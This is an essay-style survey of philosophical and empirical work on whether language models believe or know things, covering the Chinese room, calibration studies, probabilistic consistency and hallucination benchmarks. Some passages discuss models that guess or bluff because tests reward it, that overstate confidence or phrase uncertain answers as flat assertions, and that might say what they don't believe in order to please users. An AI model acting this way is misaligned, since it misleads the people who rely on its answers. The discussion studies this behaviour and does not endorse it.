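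Critics are right that a sequence of observations can leave its cause open. Lights moving across a wall, for example, could come from a film projector. But much of the text that models learn from describes causes, including what happened when somebody intervened. To correctly continue a story in which an electrician cuts the power to a traffic light, a model has to predict the effect. People also learn most causal facts from other people, and some of those facts, such as the moon's effect on the tides, were discovered without anyone intervening on the cause.

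The sceptics can reply that we understand such reports only because we already have the idea of making something happen, which we got from acting ourselves and watching other people act. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children get the idea this way, but that doesn't show it is the only way to get it.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment that resembles the traffic-light case. Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences from a hidden process and found that the models' internal states tracked the process's hidden state as well as the next symbol. So prediction can lead a model to represent the process that produced its data. This is still less than the sceptics ask for, which is that the model represent what would happen if someone interfered with the process.

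Many current systems do more than predict. A coding agent can change a line of a program, run it again and check whether the error has gone, which is a small experiment. Goddu and colleagues say that language models do not really do anything, and they would have to say the same of this agent. Their argument about causes therefore depends on their claim that models aren't agents, and they give little support for that claim in their letter beyond the comparison with tools.

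### The room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room with rulebooks for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that computers only manipulate symbols by formal rules, and that this is not enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but does not produce real understanding. Searle also concluded, more broadly, that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

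The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room, with its books and notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and leave the room, and there would still be no understanding. His critics don't accept this, because they never thought the man's own understanding was the issue. The two sides disagree about Searle's second premise, and most of the support for it comes from people's intuitions about the story.

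Cappelen and Dever think philosophers should ignore the story. They argue that hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and thought it understood their questions, and that these judgements should count for far more than a few theorists' reactions to an imaginary room. But a large number of judgements adds little if a single error could explain them all. People formed attachments to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and companies now train their products to converse as a person would. It seems better to put little weight on either the users' impressions or the theorists'.

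In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. These intentions are usually about something outside language. A program trained only on text has access to the expressions but not the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the intentions however much text it gets.

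Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with a vague "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what she means and cannot help.

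Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the argument's prediction that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test now looks weaker. One reason is that the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes a vast amount about bears, sticks and coconuts. A sceptic can still say that good advice is not understanding, but then the octopus's failure no longer supports the argument, which depends entirely on how understanding is defined.

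The premise about training data no longer fits many systems either. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images as well as text. Bender and Koller wrote only about systems trained to predict strings, so their argument could be sound and still not apply to these models.

As for models that have processed only text, Cappelen and Dever reply that speakers don't need to have encountered what they talk about, or even be able to identify it. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can still talk about them. Someone who is completely wrong about who Kurt Gödel was can still use his name to refer to him. On externalist theories of meaning, what a word refers to depends partly on the history that connects its users to the thing. People who had been to Paris wrote some of the training text, so a chain of causes connects the city to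 a chatbot's answer about it.

That answers the demand for direct contact with Paris, but a chain of causes can also connect Paris to something that isn't talking about it, such as a photocopier reproducing a page about the city. A person is different, at least in part, because she means something by the word "Paris".

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what a language model produces is strictly meaningless. Suppose Sita thinks an animal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they take her to be talking about that. Most people would still say her statement was false, because she meant the animal. So a speaker's intention helps determine what her words mean. A language model has no such intentions, they argue, so nothing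 settles what its words mean. They accept that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from its output.

A chatbot that writes about a bat in a window will usually go on to write consistently about either an animal or cricket. Whether it means one or the other depends on whether it has intentions, which is the premise in dispute. But even if its words are meaningless, it might still know things. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who recites French sentences by sound, without knowing French. The sentences may mean nothing when she says them, but she still has plenty of beliefs.

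### "Just" predicting text

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and many journalists have written similar things. The remark can be made into an argument that language models know nothing: a model predicts the next token, so it is just a token predictor, and a mere token predictor knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever call the step from "is X" to "is just X" a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

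A more careful sceptic adds the premise that prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, which is fair. They also say the premise begs the question. If "everything the model does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands, and if it excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed that the model doesn't understand.

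This second reply is hasty, because a sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as words appearing on a screen, and argue that we can explain it without mentioning understanding. The same reasoning was correct for Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof. He was responding to small changes in the posture of his trainer, who was doing the arithmetic.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a non-mental explanation to rule out a mental one. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental one must be better. Both conditions hold for Clever Hans, the horse whose apparent arithmetic was better explained by his responses to people's unintentional cues. "It is just predicting the next token" often doesn't compete with a mental explanation. A neuroscientist can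 explain why Susan walked to the café in terms of her neurons without showing that she had no belief about the café. Similarly, predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a reasoning task.

The second condition is also hard to meet. The non-mental explanation, that the model predicts the next token, is simpler because it mentions no beliefs. But it applies to every output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict which questions a model will get right. If we say instead that the model knows the capitals of Europe, we can predict that it will answer questions about them correctly.

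Grzankowski and colleagues think the sceptics have a stronger case about consciousness. People have written a great deal about their experiences, and a model trained on that writing would produce similar reports whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, a chatbot's statement that it knows something seems to be weak evidence that it does. Its correct answers about Europe are better evidence. The training text explains those answers too, but a geography textbook can explain a student's answers, and we still say the student knows them.

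### The capital of Mongolia

On the traditional definition, knowledge also requires justification. A sceptic can argue that a language model has no senses with which to gather evidence, and so has no evidence, no justification and no knowledge. A reliabilist will deny that justification requires evidence, or that knowledge requires this sort of justification. Cappelen and Dever take on the harder task of showing that models do have evidence.

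A chatbot's evidence is sometimes easy to identify. If a user tells a chatbot the colour of her car and later asks what colour the car is, the chatbot's evidence is what she said. Its evidence is harder to identify if she asks for the capital of Mongolia and it correctly answers "Ulaanbaatar". Cappelen and Dever reject the obvious answer, that its evidence is the training text, because the model did not yet understand English during training, so the text could not inform it of anything. They add that models know some things that were not in the training text and reject other things that were.

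They themselves propose that a model believes something because it is disposed to say it, and that this disposition is also the model's evidence. They compare it with our sense of grammar. A fluent speaker can immediately tell that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to say why, and we count her impression as evidence. She acquired it from long exposure to the language, as the model acquired its dispositions from long exposure to text. They even suggest that the disposition is a kind of perception, by which the model looks to see, for example, what the capital of Mongolia is.

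There are two problems with this. First, a fluent speaker's impressions of English grammar are mostly right because what is grammatical depends largely on how English speakers talk, but the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend in the same way on what people tend to write. Second, if being disposed to say something is both the belief and the evidence for it, then every belief comes with its own evidence, even a belief in a book that the model has just made up, so requiring evidence rules nothing out.

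The suggestion might still work if the strength of the disposition mattered. An experienced birdwatcher's hunch is good evidence when it is strong and her strong hunches have usually been right. A model's stronger dispositions could be evidence in much the same way if they were more often correct. But then the justification comes from the track record, and anyone who sided with BonJour about the clairvoyant will object again that the model has no access to its track record.

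Cappelen and Dever also point out that chatbots can give reasons. Asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, ChatGPT said yes and cited the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the punk bands it inspired. These are good reasons, though the model may not have used them to reach its answer.

The premise that models have no evidence is least plausible for systems with tools. An agent that opens a Mongolian government website before it answers has evidence in a fairly ordinary sense. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that models can only check one person's writing against another's, and reply that more testimony can still ease a doubt. Historians of ancient Rome often have to work this way.

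### Walking across the English Channel

One argument that language models know nothing is that a knower's statements are reasonably consistent and responsive to reality, and the models' statements are not. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It answered that Dave Yeates had set the record in 1975, at low tide, in about five hours and two minutes. They then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it said no, because the Channel is too wide and too deep. Douglas Hofstadter had put similar questions to GPT-3 and called its answers "cluelessly clueless", because the model had no idea that it had no idea.

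Nobody has to be perfect to know things, so the objection must be that models make too many mistakes, or that their mistakes are too wild or in the wrong places. Cappelen and Dever propose judging the number of mistakes against the standard of an eight-year-old child, because eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Arguments that rely on test scores also tend to go out of date. Cappelen and Dever cite a test in which an early OpenAI model produced workable plans for rearranging coloured blocks 1 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for people, and they found a slightly later model much better.

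Wild mistakes are more worrying than ordinary ones. Someone who says the capital of Missouri is St. Louis, rather than Jefferson City, has made an ordinary error, but someone who says "grilled cheese sandwiches" may not have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that a strange answer is less damaging once we can explain it. The question about the record presupposed that people had walked across the Channel, and ChatGPT's strong tendency to answer may have led it to respond as if this were true.

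Explanations of this kind are easy to invent after the event, but this one makes a testable prediction that a neutral question would get a sensible answer. The second question was more neutral, and it did get one. This result also fits the view that the wording of a question simply determines the output. Even on that view, the case against knowledge is strongest for the Channel and weaker for other subjects, because a system can be wrong about one subject and still know things about others.

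Grzankowski and colleagues answer the argument about mistakes in the wrong places with the linguist's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what shows on a given occasion. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without the separate letters, which would make the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Models have also failed on a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. They had learned the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and kept giving it even when the riddle said that the mother was dead. People make a similar mistake when they say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, forgetting that it was Noah.

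These comparisons show that a strange failure can be compatible with an ability, but not that the model has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against it. The dispute is therefore about which errors a knower can make, and nobody has a general answer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a slight change of wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to attribute the behaviour to one set of beliefs and goals.

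They mention two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. They don't discuss a problem with the second reply. If a model often says what it doesn't believe, its answers are weaker evidence that it believes anything in particular.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither the appeal to errors nor the appeal to training is decisive, and they defend a view called modest inflationism. On this view, the fact that people habitually attribute beliefs to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, though other evidence can override it, as it does for ELIZA. Beliefs, desires and knowledge may require only internal states that represent the world and have the right effects. Consciousness plausibly requires more, so Grzankowski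 and colleagues are much more cautious about attributing it. Their position depends on a minimal kind of belief still being real belief. Someone who thinks belief involves more will say that the word "belief" has changed its meaning, much as with Paul's instrumental belief.

### Where the word "belief" fits

In an earlier paper, Shanahan wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is sequence prediction. Many readers took this for the "just an X" argument. In his 2024 clarification, he says he never meant to make a claim about what models are and wishes he had written more carefully. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy in asking how people use words. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that even where "belief" is an appropriate word for a person who says something, it is not always appropriate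 for a model that says the same thing.

Shanahan illustrates the original use of "belief" with a scene in which someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in and reports back. A bare model can't do this, or anything else, by itself. A simple chatbot at least has behaviour, and Shanahan finds it natural to remark that ChatGPT thinks a colleague wrote some unfamiliar paper. But it can't go and look at the pot, so he would not say it has beliefs without adding caveats. Those caveats become less necessary as systems gain the ability to take in images, then to fetch web pages or run code, and then to control a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

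Cappelen and Dever object that plenty of people are too dogmatic to change their minds in light of evidence, and that ChatGPT can change its mind. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT was 99.9 per cent confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero.

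This is a good example of reasoning from new information, but it doesn't quite meet Shanahan's point. Somebody had to tell the chatbot about the marble, whereas even a very dogmatic person can look in the bag. Shanahan also doesn't deny that such a chatbot does something like believing. He thinks that people who mention its beliefs are speaking loosely, and that the word needs a caveat there. Cappelen and Dever disagree with this too, and argue elsewhere in *Going Whole Hog* that "ChatGPT understands questions" is neither loose talk nor pretence, and that we should take such remarks at face value.

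Most agents in 2026 belong on the level of systems that use tools, and many also take in images. A coding agent breaks a large task into parts, writes code across many files, runs tests and revises its plan when they fail. If a programmer asks whether the tests pass, the agent can run them and report back, as in Shanahan's scene but with a program in place of the pot. A few systems go further, such as PaLM-E, a Google system that joined a language model to a robotic limb and could pick out a bag of crisps from a counter when asked. Goldstein and Levinstein describe PaLM-E and mention newer models of this kind.

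An agent's place on the scale, though, can vary from one belief to another. A coding agent can inspect the program but not the pot in the programmer's kitchen, so "it believes the tests fail" needs fewer caveats than "it believes the pot is full". If the agent names the capital of Mongolia without using its tools, the case for calling that answer a belief is no better than it is for a plain chatbot.

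Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similarly mixed conclusion by a different argument. They say that most theories of belief require both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, and the evidence for stable dispositions to act is suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents have strengthened the case for such dispositions, because it is natural to explain hours of writing and testing code by what the agent takes to be true of the program and what it is trying to achieve.

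They also give reasons for doubt. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions. It typically starts each session with no memory of the last, so its beliefs don't accumulate. And its behaviour reflects pre-training, post-training and several layers of instructions, which may not give it a coherent set of goals.

The first two doubts seem weaker than the third. An employee may also get her goals at work from someone else, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs about what is in front of them. An incoherent mixture of goals is a bigger problem because, on theories such as Stalnaker's, we can tell what a system believes only by considering what it wants. One could test whether an agent's goals are coherent by giving it the same task in many different wordings and checking whether it keeps pursuing the same end by whatever means are available. Goldstein and Levinstein call for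 this kind of research on how models' strategies in games change with the prompt.

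## Tests of what models say

Researchers check whether a language model has only memorized an answer by asking for it again in different words. They also measure how often its answers are right, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its answers agree with one another. How much a result matters can depend heavily on which definition of knowledge is used.

A right answer can mislead because the model may have guessed or memorised it. A program that picks at random will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and a model whose training text included a published test can repeat the answers. Memorising isn't always a problem, since most people who know the capital of Austria memorised it, but it is when a test is meant to measure how well a model works things out. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used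 200 newly written, private questions.

A wrong answer can mislead too, because the model might have been able to give the right one. Some ConfidenceBench questions ask for a single word from a famous book, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. Some OpenAI and Google models declined to answer these, mostly because they would not reproduce copyrighted text, and the scoring counted each refusal as a random guess. That score can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the word from one that knows it and won't give it.

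### Changing the wording

Early tests of factual knowledge gave a model an unfinished sentence, or one with a gap, and checked which word it supplied. This suited models that could only continue text. But a single correct answer proved little, since rewording the sentence could change the model's answer from "Berlin" to "Hamburg". These tests are now outdated because people can ask current models questions directly, but rewording a question can still change the answer.

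Some models in 2025 gave inconsistent answers even when the wording of the question stayed the same. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even someone who didn't know Kalai's birthday could tell from these answers that the model didn't know it.

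Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's mistake probably came from how it handled the question, not from a lack of information about spelling.

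Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for consistency in models' choices rather than in their factual answers. They gave four fairly small models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, pairs of options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other qualities. They varied the order of the qualities and swapped which option came first. From each model's choices, they estimated how much weight it gave to each quality. These weights predicted 80 per cent of the choices on new problems, compared with about half by guessing. But when asked which quality had mattered most, the models gave answers that agreed with the weights only 61 per cent of the time.

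On a dispositional theory of belief, the predictable choices are some evidence that the models have beliefs, or at least something like them, about what makes a drug better. The mismatch is more relevant to justified true belief. If a justification has to be the model's real reason for its answer, a good explanation that it gives on request may not count. (The weights are themselves an estimate, so part of the mismatch may be due to errors in them.)

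### Confidence and accuracy

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and says each time that it is 80 per cent confident. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of the answers will be right. The model is overconfident if only 60 are right, and underconfident if 95 are.

A system can be well calibrated and know very little. A program that picks at random among four options and always states 25 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives 60 per cent confidence every time, although its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

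Many researchers therefore use the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. For each answer, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. With 80 right answers out of 100 at 80 per cent confidence, each right answer contributes 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, which gives an average of 0.16. If the model had given 100 per cent confidence every time, its score would have been 0.20. The program that guesses at random and gives its actual chance of being right as its confidence scores about 0.19.

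In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct, which Freedman and Toni say suggests some degree of self-knowledge. Later results vary widely between models. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among them, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than someone who guesses at random and admits it, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

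A quarter of these questions were about things that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually reported 25 per cent confidence on such questions, so they could tell that they didn't know the answer. That figure was too low, since they guessed right more than a quarter of the time.

Models that write out their reasoning seem to be better at judging whether their answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. The models became more overconfident as the tasks got harder.

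Newer models can still be badly overconfident. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

Training can reduce overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for justified confidence and penalties for confident errors. Afterwards, the model expressed low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong. The paper attributes this to a signal that the model already had but had been expressing poorly. If that is right, some other overconfident models may also have information about their own reliability that they fail to express.

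One proposal for testing the justification part of justified true belief in a model is to use its probabilities, if they are well calibrated. Calibration also bears on BonJour's example of the clairvoyant who has no reason to trust his hunches. A model that gives high confidence to its good answers and low confidence to its bad ones seems better off than the clairvoyant, since it has some information about which answers to trust. BonJour could ask what reason the model has to trust its confidence, but one could ask the same about people.

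Most users, however, never see a confidence figure. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70 per cent and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", its users will wrongly trust 15 of them. DeVilling wants models to qualify such answers and to keep flat assertions for cases such as the capital of France.

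### Probabilities that don't add up

If someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, she should think there is a 30 per cent chance of no rain. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), Freedman and Toni tested whether models follow this rule. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the probability of each of 100 uncertain claims and of its negation. For 59 per cent of the claims, the two probabilities added up to less than 90 per cent or more than 110 per cent.

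They also compared claims with vaguer versions. For example, if "left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people" is true, then "left-handed people have at least as high an average IQ as right-handed people" is also true, so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first. GPT-4o gave the vaguer claim a higher probability in only 74 per cent of such pairs.

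Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the same kind of inconsistency in 15 models' forecasts of share prices. They put each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 40 per cent that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33 per cent that it would fall in the next range up, and 81.67 per cent that it would fall in either, instead of 78.33 per cent, the sum of the first two.

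A gambler could exploit this. Suppose the model's probabilities are the prices of tickets that each pay a dollar if the event happens. The gambler buys tickets for the two separate ranges at 40 and 38.33 cents and sells one for the combined range at 81.67 cents. Whatever the share does, the payouts cancel and he keeps 3.34 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. According to a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules.

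Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a gambler could guarantee against each model. It averaged about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked for the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 per cent for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make its forecasts about ten times more inconsistent. A news headline about the company made them worse, and so did instructions to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range. But simply giving the model those frequencies made its forecasts more consistent.

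Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent. They add that a model's stated probabilities may not correspond to anything it believes. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that it is unclear what a degree of belief would be in a language model. It also questions whether models should be consistent at all, since people who disagree with each other wrote the training text, and a model that captured that text properly would be inconsistent too.

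But that argument seems mistaken, because a good model of the text isn't necessarily a good source of information. A historian may correctly describe contradictory accounts of a battle, but we expect her own account to be consistent. Developers want that consistency from a chatbot, whether or not they expect it from a base model.

Inconsistent probabilities count most strongly against a model having knowledge under definitions that require coherent beliefs, though people's judgements of probability are often inconsistent too. The predictive definition requires only that a model's beliefs about relevant consequences are probably correct, so a three-point error about a share price shouldn't stop a model from knowing that Paris is in France.

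People should also change their confidence when they get new evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, and connected the test to justified true belief. Both models became more confident when they received good evidence for the right answer, but they handled misleading evidence less well. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 stated 74 per cent confidence without any evidence. With a misleading explanation, its stated confidence rose to 93 per cent, but only 2 per cent of its answers were right.

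Kim and colleagues also gave the models explanations that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which resembles a Gettier case. Someone who noticed the fault should not have become much more confident. GPT-3.5's confidence rose to 99 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell from 92 to 83. GPT-4o may therefore have been responding partly to the quality of the reasoning. Its confidence was still far too high, since it got only 54 per cent of those answers right.

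### Belief, knowledge and fact

If a user tells a chatbot that she believes knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and then asks whether she believes this, the correct answer is yes, even if the claim is false. When researchers asked GPT-4o a question like this, it replied that it couldn't tell.

The question comes from KaBLE, a test that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) describe in *Belief in the Machine*. They collected 500 true statements from ten fields, such as "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994", and made a false version of each with a small change, such as replacing Japan with the UK. They put all 1,000 statements into 13 kinds of question to make 13,000 questions. Some ask whether a statement is true, others ask whether the user or a third person believes it, and others concern knowledge about knowledge, such as whether James knows that Mary knows something.

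Suzgun and colleagues tested 15 models, from families such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models correctly confirmed that a user held a belief 92.1 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. They did better with other people's false beliefs, at 80.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models did not firmly grasp that only truths can be known.

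These results are about whether models understand the words "believe" and "know", not whether they know things. A small child can know there is milk in the fridge before she understands what knowledge is. So a model can fail KaBLE and still know that QR codes came from Japan, by any of the definitions except perhaps a very strict one that requires a knower to be able to reflect on what it knows.

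The failures may not show that models misunderstand belief. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), Nguyen and Salim repeated one KaBLE task on ten freely downloadable models, using 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the user's claim was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

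The models' accuracy also depended on how confident the user claimed to be. When the user claimed to be 80 per cent confident, the five largest models gave the right answer at least 73 per cent of the time for both true and false claims. When the user claimed to be 100 per cent confident, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model.

Nguyen and Salim think the models were answering the wrong question. Many of them checked whether the user's claim was true, when the question was only whether the user believed it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning about false claims, the answer was right 25 per cent of the time when the reasoning mainly checked the facts, and 76 per cent of the time when it didn't. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they added an instruction not to check facts. For "believe" and three similar phrases, accuracy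 on false claims rose from 48 to 81 per cent. An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent.

So in many cases the models answered wrongly but could answer correctly when given one extra sentence of instruction. The mistake is also fairly understandable, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot what they themselves believe, and a user who mentions a false belief about arthritis usually needs a correction. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models. Nearly a fifth of the answers about false claims were still wrong after the instruction, which might reflect a misunderstanding of belief or further confusion about the task.

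### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations have ordinary statistical causes, starting in pre-training. A model can learn a spelling rule from examples because the rule applies to many words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one appears once or never in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

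Producing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and Kalai and colleagues formalise this as a theorem. Suppose a base model produces only statements about birthdays, and there are 1,000 plausible false ones. We can use the model to test whether a statement is true by accepting any statement it gives a probability above one in 1,000. If this test wrongly accepts 200 of the false statements, they will together make up more than 20 per cent of what the model produces.

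Suppose we test the sorting on a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are false. If the model wrongly accepts a fifth of the false ones, it makes a mistake on a tenth of the mixture. The model therefore produces errors at least twice as often as it makes this kind of sorting mistake. Kalai and colleagues prove that roughly the same relationship holds when the model also rejects some true statements, as long as it is well calibrated in a certain sense and false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

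One consequence is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already derived a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Such a model would be very bad at predicting text, though, which is what pre-training rewards.

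Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with only a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

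"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests should state a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is exactly 75 per cent sure then gains 0.75 points on average from being right and loses 0.75 from being wrong, so its average score is zero whether it answers or says "I don't know". A less confident model should decline to answer. Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for the same purpose.

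The argument about scoring shows that scoring rewards models for guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in finished chatbots comes from that reward. DeVilling blames the people who rate answers during post-training, who tend to prefer a confident, complete answer to an admission of ignorance. Both explanations could be right, and they would call for different remedies.

If Kalai and colleagues are right, many hallucinations are closer to bluffs than to false beliefs. On Sartwell's definition, a guess is not a belief, so it can't be knowledge even when it is true. Zagzebski's definition requires the knower to aim at the truth, and a model that has learned to produce whatever scores best is aiming at something slightly different, even if the two usually coincide. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers gives lucky guesses the same credit as answers the model had good grounds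 for.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and only three leading models scored above 0 when the test came out in November. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it got 53 per cent of the questions right.

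The same article gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not among all questions. Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a right answer to 47 per cent of the questions, and 88 per cent of those were wrong answers, or about 41 per cent of the whole test. By this measure, a model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

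Newer models do much better. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives October 2026 results for two of them on the original test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers more models, using a version of the test from the same month that leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table converts their figures into shares of all questions. The last column gives right answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

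| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 53% | 41% | 6% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 63% | 19% | 18% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | original | 51% | 7% | 42% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

(Figures are approximate and may not add up to exactly 100.)

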